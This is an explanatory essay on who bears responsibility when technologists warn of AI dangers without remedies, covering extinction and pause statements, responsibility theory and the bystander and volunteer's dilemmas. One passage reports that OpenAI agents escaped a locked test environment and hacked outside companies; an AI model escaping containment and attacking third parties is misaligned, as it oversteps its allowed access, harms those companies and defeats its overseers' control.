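# Who is held responsible when technologists warn of dangers without offering remedies

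## Warnings, remedies and the kinds of responsibility

People who build or study a technology sometimes warn publicly that it is dangerous. Some also propose a remedy, such as banning a substance, and name the government that must act. A warning without a remedy names no specific measure, or no party that must carry it out. In a prominent example, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement about artificial intelligence (AI) on 30 May 2023, declaring that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a ..." on a par with pandemics and nuclear war.

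Hundreds of people signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The chief executives of three leading AI companies also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The leaders of Meta did not. Other signatories include Bill Gates, the US congressman Ted Lieu and professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The statement was therefore signed by people who build AI, people who study it and at least one person who votes on laws about it, and any of them could have read it as addressed to someone else.

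In the sentence, the signatories call mitigating the risk of extinction a global priority but propose no measure for doing so. A reader cannot tell whether they wanted licences for large models, a treaty, a pause or simply more research. They also don't specify who should act. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war perhaps points towards governments, but that is an inference. In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, went slightly further. He called for guardrails, institutions and "global action", and said that the AI industry and governments both needed to confront the risk. He did not specify a duty that either could be blamed for neglecting.

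The omission fits the organisers' aims. In their preamble, they said they wanted to "open up discussion" and make it common knowledge that many experts took the most severe risks seriously. In a launch post, *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs top academics*, they hoped to make the subject more respectable to discuss. By that standard, omitting a remedy was not a failure, and a list of demands might well have put off some signatories. Two years later, the heads of AI companies had still not settled on a remedy. Pillay (2025) reported in *The ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ That Looms Over Today’s AI Leaders* that Hassabis had proposed new international institutions to monitor AI, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta thought the way to make the technology safe was to spread it widely. Hassabis also said that "probably too much" responsibility rested on the people leading the technology, and that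 society needed to think about what governing bodies it wanted.

### Four kinds of responsibility

"Responsibility" in a remark like that one can mean several things. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished these meanings in 1968 with a story about a sea captain, which the encyclopedia entry *Responsibility* quotes. The captain loses his ship and maintains that exceptional winter storms were responsible. A criminal court finds him responsible for negligence, a civil court finds him responsible for the lost lives and property, and Hart adds that he is morally responsible for the deaths. The captain uses the word to name a cause, whereas the courts use it to settle who must answer to the law. Hart drew four senses from the story: role, causal, liability and capacity responsibility.

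Responsibility for dangerous technologies can usefully be divided in a similar way into four kinds. A party has causal responsibility if it contributed to a harm or risk. It has an obligation if others expect it to act on a risk, whoever caused it. It has capability if it has the skill, resources and authority to reduce the risk. It has liability if it must pay or face punishment under the law when harm occurs.

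Suppose that the gas heater in a rented flat leaks carbon monoxide. A fitter installed it badly last winter, so he has causal responsibility. The lease requires the landlord to keep the heater safe, so she has the obligation, although she has never touched it. She can't repair it herself, but a gas engineer with the training, parts and licence has the capability. If the tenant falls ill, a court will make the fitter's employer pay, so the employer has the liability. (In real life some of these would overlap.) The tenant, who breathes the gas, has none of the four. Now suppose that the fitter says only that making the heater safe should be a priority for the whole building. He is right, and his warning helps because the tenant can open a window. But the landlord may assume that he will come back and fix the heater, and nobody has called the engineer, so it keeps leaking.

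Causal responsibility settles little, partly because causes are easy to find. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) adapt Hart's scheme to AI and count a condition as a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. In the heater example, bad fitting, a closed window and the lack of an alarm may together suffice to poison the tenant, and without any one of them the set no longer suffices. The fitter is therefore a cause, but so is the tenant who shut the window. Porter and colleagues treat causal responsibility as a precondition of moral responsibility and of legal liability. It cannot determine which of the people who caused the harm should pay, still less who should do the repair.

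Obligations need to be judged by other standards. Porter and colleagues propose that a duty should be clear, suit its context, be achievable with the actor's capabilities and support, and not conflict with the actor's other duties. Their example of an unachievable duty is requiring a human driver to take over instantly from a self-driving car. Their example of conflicting duties is an engineer ordered to deliver a product on time when doing so would make it unsafe. Hart's "capacity" is narrower than capability. It covers mental powers such as understanding and self-control, and a person may have all of those but lack the tools or authority to act.

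Levy (2019), in *Taking Responsibility for Responsibility*, makes a related case about public health. Governments and doctors often call on individuals to take responsibility for their own health, but the capacity to choose well and the circumstances in which people choose are unequally distributed. Levy concludes that it is better for policy to hold responsible those who shape that distribution, because they have the resources to change it. The argument is about diet and disease. It applies to technology only where users lack the means to protect themselves, and is much weaker where they have the means, as the tenant does with the window.

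Another mistake is to treat responsibility as a fixed quantity, so that a larger share for one party leaves less for the rest. *Responsibility as an Obstacle to Good Policy* rejects this with the case of two independent assassins who both shoot the mayor. Either bullet would have killed her, and each assassin is fully responsible. The article finds that people nonetheless tend to excuse one agent once they have identified another as responsible. If so, a warning that points to governments can lead the public to hold companies less responsible, even though nothing about the companies has changed.

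### The parties to AI risk

For AI, those who might be held responsible fall into four broad groups. Developers build the models, and frontier developers train the most capable general-purpose ones. Governments make and enforce the rules, with the help of regulators and standards bodies. Civil society includes outside researchers, journalists, charities and campaigners. Users are the people who use the systems or live with the results. Deployers, which fall between developers and users, are organisations that use an AI system built by someone else in their own product or work, such as a hospital that summarises patients' notes with a bought-in model.

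The kinds of responsibility do not correspond neatly to these groups. Developers most clearly cause the dangers and know most about their systems, but no developer has authority over its rivals. A government has authority over every firm within its borders but may lack the expertise to use it. Civil society can investigate and publicise problems, but often without access to the systems. Dividing responsibility this way encourages each party to wait for another to act, which is why *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) defined responsibility by capability, obligation and causal influence together.

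Porter and colleagues exclude the AI system itself from moral and legal responsibility, arguing that it cannot choose not to act as it does and noting that no legal system treats such a system as a person. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) reports two surveys, of 200 people each, about bail decisions in which either an AI or a human gave advice or decided. Respondents, however, gave AI and human agents equal shares of blame, liability and causal responsibility, though they were less willing to give the AI responsibility for carrying out and overseeing the task.

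The surveys also bear on the fourfold division, because answers about eight notions of responsibility fell into two clusters. One contained task, power, authority and obligation, and the other contained blame, praise, liability and cause. At least in this one setting, people seem to distinguish who should act from who is at fault, but not obligation from power. The example of the landlord and the gas engineer shows why a person can have one of these without the other.

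### Who owns a public problem

Sociologists have long asked how an obligation comes to rest on one party rather than another. In *The Culture of Public Problems* (1981), a book about drinking and driving, Joseph Gusfield argued that people construct public problems. *Boire ou conduire*, Gardella's (2009) review of the French translation, sets out Gusfield's terms. A group owns a problem if it can create or steer the problem's public definition. Causal responsibility belongs to whoever the public sees as the cause, who may not pass the test that Porter and colleagues use. Political responsibility belongs to the public institutions whose job is to solve the problem. The terms depend on one another, because an owner who persuades people of one cause has already pointed them towards one sort of solution and the institution that would deliver it.

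Road accidents show this mechanism. From the 1920s, the National Safety Council and the traffic safety movement in the United States spread the view that accidents come mainly from the behaviour of individual drivers. In the 1960s, a rival movement for car safety, which drew on Ralph Nader and consumer activists, started from the damage that crashes do to bodies and vehicles, and so could point to manufacturers' reluctance to build sturdier cars. Even drink-driving can be blamed on the car. Gardella observes that if the fault lies in a car that starts for a drunk driver, the remedy is a breathalyser wired to the ignition. Research and policy mostly focused on the driver instead. Moore (2017), in *Making visible the politics and ethics of alcohol policy research*, describes the result as a drama about the "killer drunk", which attributed accidents to the motorist's moral failings and left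 institutions and roads out of view. Gusfield saw this as a political and ethical choice that the facts did not require.

Gusfield's book explains how a definition comes to be accepted better than it explains how that definition affects the number of deaths. Gardella complains that Gusfield neither follows the controversy over car safety in detail nor studies the resources of the movements on each side. Gusfield also moves at times from analysing the law as symbolism to suggesting that it does not work, without closely observing how police, judges and drivers apply it. The distinctions hold despite this criticism, but they cannot show which assignment of responsibility saves lives.

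*How Citizens Think about National Issues*, a study in political psychology, makes a similar distinction between causal responsibility, for an issue's origin, and treatment responsibility, for its relief. It proposes that people's opinions on an issue depend chiefly on whom they hold responsible for it. The study tested this idea on poverty, racial inequality, crime and terrorism by giving participants questionnaires before and after they watched videotapes on those subjects. "Treatment" is slightly broader than Gusfield's political responsibility because private companies, as well as public bodies, can treat a problem, and the broader term fits AI better.

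*Interest in disinterestedness in the epidemiology of health systems and services* (Spinelli, 2023) summarises Gusfield's account, in which the owner of a problem earns authority by answering how the problem is possible, what to do about it and who does it. The sentence of May 2023 answers none of these questions, so the signatories drew attention to a problem but left its ownership open. Others had an interest in owning the problem. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a paper on AI governance, cites a count by the advocacy organisation Public Citizen, which found that AI lobbying relationships in the United States rose by 120 percent from 2022 to 2023 and that 85 percent of the 2023 lobbyists represented corporate interests. The count indicates who was lobbying while the problem's definition was still unsettled, though it is a weaker measure of their influence.

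### Naming, blaming and claiming

While Gusfield looks at a problem from the side of those who define it, Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1981), in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, start from the person harmed and ask how an injury turns into a dispute. The person must first recognise that an experience has been injurious, which is called naming. The next step is blaming, in which the person attributes the injury to someone's fault and believes that something might be done about it. In the third step, claiming, the person tells the party at fault and asks for a remedy. A dispute exists if that party refuses, wholly or in part, and a delay that the claimant takes for resistance counts as a refusal.

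Felstiner and colleagues give the example of asbestosis, a lung disease. Shipyard workers who installed insulation had long taken it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. Asbestosis became an acknowledged disease and a basis for compensation only when the workers came to see this as a problem. A worker who then holds his employer or the insulation's manufacturer responsible has moved on to blaming. Felstiner and colleagues hold that most cases drop out at these early stages, when people don't notice they have been harmed, or notice but blame no one, or complain to friends but not to the party responsible. They also hold that social position affects who drops out. Cheaper courts may therefore mainly help people who had already got as far as a dispute.

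They also distinguish a grievance from a complaint against no one in particular, such as one about the weather or inflation. The extinction statement comes close to the second. It is an act of naming, made forceful by its signatories, but it contains no blame or claim.

The framework fits imperfectly because it deals with injuries that people have already suffered, and extinction has not happened. A shipyard worker can also take all three steps himself, but when builders warn about their own technology, the party most open to blame does the naming, and somebody else has to do the blaming and claiming. That other party may have no injury to show and no recognised right to complain. *Between Niti and Nyaya* says that a remedy needs both a party to hold responsible and a party entitled to complain. A warning can be true and convince nearly everyone even when there is neither.

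### Three tests

These distinctions lead to three questions to ask about any warning about a technology, whether it came from the builders or outsiders, and whether or not it offered a remedy.

The first question is whether anyone named a responsible party, in the warning or afterwards. A named agency, company or profession counts, as does a class of firms that a law defines clearly enough for each firm to know it belongs. "Society", "the world" and "the industry" do not count, because no one can take a claim to them.

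The second is whether that party changed its conduct. A promise is weaker evidence than a change in practice, and a conditional commitment, which binds only if, say, rivals do the same, is weaker still. It also matters how many parties change. If one manufacturer recalls its heaters and nine keep selling the same model, the first has behaved well but most tenants are no safer.

The third is whether harm, or exposure to it, then fell. A working mitigation is a measure that most of those who could cause the harm follow, and after which harm or exposure measurably falls. Exposure has to stand in for harm where the feared event is rare or has never happened, because people can count dangerous experiments not run or tonnes of a gas not released, but not extinctions avoided. A fall does not by itself show that the warning worked, since harm can decline for unrelated reasons. In the flat, a lower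 carbon monoxide reading might mean that the engineer has been, or only that the tenant has switched the heater off because the weather is warmer.

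## What AI warnings ask for, and of whom

People in computing were warning about their own machines long before the statement of May 2023, and some of them proposed remedies. The measures proposed in six prominent warnings, published between 1960 and 2026, range from none to a pause of fixed minimum length. Usually nobody is bound to act. Some of the writers and signatories say who should act, but they name parties with no duty to listen, and they seldom promise anything themselves.

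### Six warnings

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) feared above all that machines would act faster than people could understand them. Learning machines already existed, and one could beat its programmer at checkers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. A human critic might work out what such a machine was doing only after it had finished. Wiener imagined a bottle factory, set to maximise output, that bankrupts its owner by making bottles nobody will buy, and a machine trained on war games that wins a real war on points but loses the country. He advised that human understanding should develop in step with the machines' performance, and that "we" should use our full imagination to see where new powers may lead. The first part of this advice is roughly what people now call pacing, but he did not say who should hold the machines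 back if understanding lagged.

Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, went much further in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He worried about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology because their products could copy themselves and small groups could make them without rare materials or large facilities. He rejected defensive shields as at least as dangerous as the threat, and proposed what he called relinquishment, which meant not developing the most dangerous technologies and not pursuing some kinds of knowledge. His model was the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons. Because the new technologies were mostly commercial, he expected that relinquishment would need verification on an unprecedented scale and that this would meet strong resistance, but he did not say who would run the inspections.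 Scientists and engineers would also have to adopt something like the Hippocratic oath and blow the whistle even at great personal sacrifice.

Joy also came closest to binding himself, and none of the later statements contains a commitment even as strong as his. He was working on making software more reliable, which he believed made the world safer, and he wrote that if he came to believe the opposite he would be "morally obligated to stop this work". This commitment was weak, since he alone would judge whether the condition was met and reliable software was not among the things he wanted to relinquish.

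The most specific of the six is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published in March by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. Its 31,810 signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not stop quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The signatories also wanted new regulators, tracking of large computing resources, watermarks and liability for harm caused by AI. Any company able to train a system more powerful than GPT-4 would have known the letter was meant for it. But as Fortune (2023) pointed out, the signatories wanted a "verifiable" pause without explaining how anyone would verify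 it, and nothing obliged a lab to reply.

The extinction statement followed in May, but it proposed no measure and named no addressee. On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published its one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence (AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks). *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the full text. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". They don't say who would impose the prohibition or who would decide that the conditions had been met. Signatories also disagree about whether the statement calls for a ban. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense",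 whereas another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban.

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government for help.

| Warning | Danger | Measure | Who should carry it out | Do the signers bind themselves? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener, 1960 | Machines too fast for people to understand or stop, pursuing the wrong purpose | None beyond foresight | "We" | No |
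| Joy, 2000 | Self-replicating robots, organisms and nanomachines, within reach of small groups | Relinquishment, with verification, an oath and whistleblowing | Scientists and engineers for the oath; nobody in particular for verification | Only conditionally |
| Future of Life Institute, March 2023 | Propaganda, lost jobs, loss of control of civilisation | A pause of at least six months, then shared protocols and regulation | All AI labs; failing that, governments | No |
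| Center for AI Safety, May 2023 | Extinction | None | Nobody in particular | No |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Harms from economic obsolescence to extinction | Prohibition until two conditions hold | Nobody in particular | No |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | AI progress that outruns understanding and control | Development of tools for pacing | The US government, in support of an international effort | No |

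Four of the six warnings include some kind of measure, so it would be unfair to say these people only raise alarms. The last column of the table has the fewest entries.

### The employees' request, sentence by sentence

The signatories of the 2026 statement have the most direct power over the technology. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list made on 28 July by a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Andrew Trask estimated from LinkedIn headcounts that only 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's and DeepMind's. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes his figures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (thezvi, 2026).

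But the minority included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Stan (2026) reports in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies. Several bosses therefore signed the "employees' statement", although its name suggests staff bypassing their bosses.

The signatories of the seven-sentence text begin by saying that AI could bring a dramatically better future but that nothing guarantees this. They then report that the leading AI companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", which is an odd way for those companies' chief scientists to put it, since the belief is presumably theirs. They warn that capabilities may accelerate beyond "our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Wiener had much the same worry about machines that played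 checkers.

The fourth sentence introduces the remedy with two hedges: industry, government and society at large "may need the option to buy time". They might not need the option, and they could have it without using it. As Stan notes, the signatories don't ask anyone to slow down now. They also don't say which of the three parties would decide when to start.

The signatories explain in the fifth sentence why none of them acts alone. Each company, and each country, is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". A lab that slows down alone loses a lot of ground to its rivals and does little for safety, because they keep advancing the frontier. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by pressing on, whatever the others do, although all would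 be better off if all held back. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a comment beneath the statement that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

"Willing" is the right word, because labs are able to stop. That same month, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, Axios reported. A lab can evidently halt for a while when it sees a strong enough reason. Because of competitive pressure, a long unilateral slowdown would harm a company, but that does not explain why the company could not promise to slow down if its rivals did the same. Such a promise would do it little harm for as long as the rivals refused.

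In the sixth sentence, the signatories say that the "technical and governance tools" to pace progress across the frontier are missing, but they describe none of these tools. They presumably mean ways to check what a rival is training, which Fortune found missing from the letter of March 2023.

The first request in the statement, in its seventh sentence, is for the US government to "support an international effort to develop" the tools. This is a modest request. The government need not lead the effort, which has no convenor, budget or deadline, and participants would have no duty to use the tools they develop. An administration could grant the request in full by funding some research and holding a conference, without delaying any company's model training. The statement names a responsible party, but it gives no task to the companies, which know most about how their work could be measured or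 limited.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the text and then went further. "I'd also like to see labs start designing these mechanisms voluntarily", he wrote, even before the government gets involved. The argument from competition does not apply here, because a lab can design a verification scheme without slowing down. Schulman was commenting in a personal capacity, though, and did not say his own company would do so.

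### Reasons for leaving the remedy out

Part of the explanation is that every detail gives somebody a reason not to sign. In a magazine article that Low (2023) reposted, Dan Hendrycks said the organisers of the May 2023 statement settled on "risk of extinction" even though many of them were also concerned about other risks.

The dispute over the 2025 statement shows the problem more clearly. Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, recounts the dispute in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, published under the name thezvi. Dean Ball objected that any workable version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". He said he would have kept silent if the signatories had simply said that nobody should ever build superintelligence. The condition about proving safety troubled him because he could not see how existing research could continue under it. This surprised Daniel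 Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI and imagined that the drafters had added the condition to win over people like Ball. Mowshowitz doubts that Ball would really have kept silent, but if he would have, conceding that condition led him to oppose the statement.

Signature counts don't show whether brevity works. The one-sentence statement of 2025 has 134,015 signatures, about four times as many as the pause letter, but it came out two and a half years later, after more publicity about AI. *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,324 signatures when Willison (2026) checked in early August, but only employees of frontier developers could sign it.

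Another reason is expertise, since someone who knows how a neural network misbehaves may have no idea how to draft a treaty. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, argued that people may call for a rule before they can specify it, as those who demanded a ban on child labour did before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that child labour rules are far easier to implement. He seems right, because an inspector can see a child in a factory, but there is no agreed way to recognise a superintelligence in advance. The expertise argument is weakest for the 2026 statement, because some of the missing tools are technical and the signatories are technical experts.

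The most interesting defence is that a warning creates common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A researcher who privately favours slowing down may keep quiet for fear of being alone, and a public list of a thousand colleagues removes that fear. The 2025 statement gives this as its purpose in the preamble, and Schulman gave it as his reason for signing in 2026. The blogger Scott Alexander defended the order this implies, in which people first establish that they care and then work out specific plans.

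That is reasonable for a first statement. By the third or fourth, readers may fairly ask for the plans. Even if it is common knowledge that many people are worried, each of them may expect someone else to act. But specific demands have drawbacks too. Mowshowitz thinks the pause letter weakened the extinction statement, because opponents have used the letter for years to mock anyone who warns about advanced AI, including people who never wanted a pause.

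### What the pause signatories wanted

The best evidence about motives concerns the letter that did contain a remedy. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, then students at MIT, asked early signatories why they had signed. For their course paper, *Why They're Worried* (2023), they sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. The small, self-selected sample can't represent all the signatories, but it is still revealing because the respondents were among the experts whose names gave the letter its authority.

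Almost none of these signatories expected a pause. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, doubted that anyone who signed the letter did. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. Most worried about disinformation, fraud, lost jobs, the treatment of low-paid data workers and the concentration of power in a few companies, and did not share the letter's more apocalyptic fears.

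They signed to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought that the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Alan Winfield, a roboticist, wanted to reach regulators, who he said would make a difference when a thousand signatures would not. Joe Kwon, a researcher, said he would be happy if the letter drew public attention to the risks and to proposed regulation, even if the moratorium failed. So for many of the people who made it, the most specific demand among the six warnings was mainly a way to get attention. The fact that a warning proposes a measure is therefore weak evidence that its signatories expect anyone to carry it out.

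Struckman and Kupiec asked their interviewees what should happen next. All of them wanted some regulation, but their proposals differed. One wanted outsiders to be able to examine training data, and another wanted less public access to the largest models. A few suggested possible controls like those on nuclear and biological weapons. James Koppel, who works on software quality, thought that nobody could safely build anything more powerful than GPT-4. Struckman and Kupiec found these ideas much less defined than the worries behind them, and they praised the letter for offering something concrete that people could rally around. That counts somewhat against the view that only vague texts attract support.

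Several interviewees blamed competition more than the companies. Struckman and Kupiec call this pressure Moloch, after the monster in Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl", and report that Tegmark blamed it for the state of AI development. Although the pressure is real, nobody can regulate it or take it to court.

### Whom the warnings serve

Critics have long complained that such warnings draw attention away from harms that are already happening and from the choices of the companies involved. Some of the sharpest critics were researchers whom the pause letter cited. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell wrote "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. DAIR, Gebru's research institute, published their response on its website as *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They held that the harms of AI are "real and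 present and follow from the acts of people and corporations", and that regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these, as Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reported.

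This dispute is about whether the machine or the company is causally responsible, much like the one over drunk drivers and unsafe cars.

The signatories can partly answer this criticism. The pause letter mentions propaganda and lost jobs, and Vardi told Struckman and Kupiec that "we must deal with the clear and present danger" whether or not doomsday was coming. *Attention on existential risk from AI*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, argues that concern about extinction has probably not crowded out concern about present harms. However, the signatories' private worries do not show how their texts affect public debate. The criticism fits the extinction statement better than the pause letter, because the statement is a single sentence that mentions no other harm from AI.

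Other critics suspected self-interest. Diomidis Spinellis, in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, pointed out that a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4 would mainly restrain OpenAI and give other companies, many of which employed signatories, time to catch up. Elon Musk was one of the best-known signatories, and his foundation was the Future of Life Institute's largest listed donor in 2021, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Bender added that talk of doom helps AI companies by making them seem much more powerful than they are. Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little* counts this among the worthwhile critiques.

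Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, calls the general pattern "criti-hype", meaning criticism that accepts promoters' inflated claims and merely turns the promises into threats. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applied the idea to warnings about AI. Vinsel's own target was wider and included academics. In a later essay, which NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises, he complained that researchers who denounce the harms of technology then study whatever new invention is fashionable instead of the ones already hurting people.

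Kokotajlo's experience suggests otherwise. He recalls hearing people at OpenAI say "We need to sell the public on AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence, because otherwise an angry public would not let them build it. If his account is right, these insiders thought reassuring the public would help them more than frightening it. But this is one man's memory, and a company could well want investors to be awed by its product and voters to think it safe. The charge of hype also fits some warnings much better than others. It fits the 2025 statement poorly, because the statement would prohibit what several AI companies say they are trying to build, and its signatories include a retired admiral who isn't selling an AI model.

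On the day the extinction statement appeared, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) asked in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* whether its signatories thought that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. If so, they argued, the industry leaders among the signatories should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to national governments. If not, more urgent risks should come first, including the people who control AI and use it to gather wealth and power. Lazar and colleagues thought that most signatories did not see so immediate a threat. They also warned that the regulations these leaders favoured would entrench their power, and that the leaders wanted to profit from bringing people fire while "be[ing] trusted as the firefighters".

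Three years later, the claim about urgency has lost much of its force. *Pacing the Frontier* says that leading companies may be close to automating AI research, with a real risk of losing control. That puts the executives who signed it much nearer to the first position, in which Lazar and colleagues would have them close their data centres. They would presumably reply with the statement's fifth sentence, that a company that shuts down alone leaves its rivals running. This is a fair answer to the demand that one company close, but a company could still say publicly at what level of danger it would stop and what it would need from its rivals before then.

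## Why a shared task can go undone

A group can leave a task undone even when all its members want it done. Sometimes one member could do it alone, but each hopes that another will. Sometimes the task needs several members at once, and nobody wants to start without the rest. A company that waits for its rivals may be as worried as the people who criticise it for waiting. Naming one responsible party works well when that party can do the task alone, but may achieve little when several have to act together.

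### Bystanders

In 1964, a man stabbed Kitty Genovese to death in a residential part of New York. The New York Times reported that at least 38 witnesses had seen the attack and that none had phoned the police. Commentators blamed apathy and moral decay. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, the psychologists Darley and Latané (1968) suspected that the number of witnesses was part of the reason. Each witness could see lights and figures in other windows, but not what those people were doing. Each could suppose that somebody had already called, and would bear only a small share of the blame if nobody had. Darley and Latané called this diffusion of responsibility, in which several parties could act, each expects another to do so, and the task goes undone.

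They tested the idea on 72 students at New York University. Each student sat alone in a small room and discussed the problems of college life over an intercom with other students, whose voices were actually recordings. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student couldn't find out what the others were doing. In one recording, a student mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and later began to stammer, choke and beg for help. The experimenters varied how many people the real student thought were listening, and timed how long he or she took to leave the room and report the seizure.

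| People who could hear the seizure, as the student believed | Students | Reported it by the end of the fit | Average time to respond | Implied chance that at least one person reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The student alone | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| The student and one other | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| The student and four others | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column uses a formula from a footnote in Darley and Latané. If each of n listeners reports the seizure with probability P, at least one does so with probability 1 − (1 − P)^n. By the end of the fit, the victim was about as likely to get help from five hesitant listeners as from one prompt listener. But the group was much slower to start. After 45 seconds, a lone listener would have helped in about half of cases, and a group of five in none.

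Many of the students who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands and sweating palms, and they asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right, so they were not indifferent. Students in the larger groups said that their awareness of the other listeners had not affected what they did, but judging by the figures, it probably had.

Bystanders can respond much better in real emergencies. *Would I be Helped?* (2019), by Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, notes that later research questions the newspaper's account of the Genovese murder. The study examined surveillance videos of 219 street conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of the conflicts, and on average nearly four did. Each additional bystander raised the odds that somebody would help by about 10%. The study counted even a calming gesture as intervention, and the cameras covered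 busy city centres where some onlookers had probably been drinking. Earlier studies that relied on case files or on observers in bars found lower rates, one as low as 10.8%, perhaps because such records miss small gestures.

The videos are consistent with the experiment. Philpot and colleagues did not compare people in crowds with people on their own, so each onlooker may well have been less likely to help than a lone passer-by. A crowd can still contain enough potential helpers to make up for each person's lower likelihood of helping.

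Neither study is about organisations. The students had a few minutes, could not talk to one another and only needed to walk down a corridor. Companies and ministries have months or years, can talk to each other and employ people to look out for risks, which should make diffusion easier to overcome. But a company that acts on a risk may lose customers to competitors that do not, a disadvantage that someone who breaks up a street fight does not face. Perhaps the experiment's most useful lesson for organisations is that sincere worry is poor evidence that anyone will act.

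### The volunteer's dilemma

In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, the sociologist Diekmann (1985) modeled the bystanders' problem as a game with N parties. If at least one party acts, every party gains b. Each party that acts also loses c, which is smaller than b. A party that knew the others would do nothing would act, because b − c is greater than zero. A party that knew somebody else would act would do nothing and keep all of b. Each party's best choice therefore depends on what the others do.

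Suppose that the parties are alike, cannot communicate, and each abstain with probability q. A party that acts is certain of b − c. A party that abstains gets b unless all N − 1 others abstain too, so it can expect b(1 − q^(N−1)). In a mixed equilibrium, where the parties leave their choices to chance, both options must be worth the same to them. Otherwise each would simply take the better one. Setting the two equal gives q^(N−1) = c/b, and therefore

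q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1)).

The probability that all N parties abstain is q^N = (c/b)^(N/(N−1)). The results below assume that acting costs a fifth of what each party gains, so c/b = 0.2.

| Number of parties | Chance that a given party acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |

A larger group fails more often, even though it has more potential volunteers and still needs only one. Each party faces a 20% chance that all the others will abstain, whatever the size of the group, because at any other figure it would have a clear reason to act or to abstain. The group fails only if that party abstains too, which is more likely in a larger group. The chance that nobody acts therefore rises towards 20% as the group grows.

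The parties gain nothing by waiting, since each can expect b − c, the same as it would get by acting for certain. In other equilibria, one particular party acts, the rest do not, and nobody has a reason to change. The difficulty is choosing which party acts. Diekmann finds a definite answer to what a rational player should do only when the players can communicate freely. If the tenants of a building with a leaking heater agree that the one on the second floor will ring the engineer, the dilemma disappears. A law that names a party can have the same effect.

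In experiments, groups do better than the formula implies. *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found that individuals volunteered less in larger groups, as the theory predicts, but that it became rarer for nobody to volunteer. In *The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect* (Campos-Mercade, 2020), bystanders watched another participant lose money until one of them paid to stop the loss. Most people helped at once if nobody else could, and waited if there were two or four potential helpers. Yet victims with more bystanders got help sooner. About 30% of the participants never helped, and a large group is less likely than a small one to consist entirely of such people.

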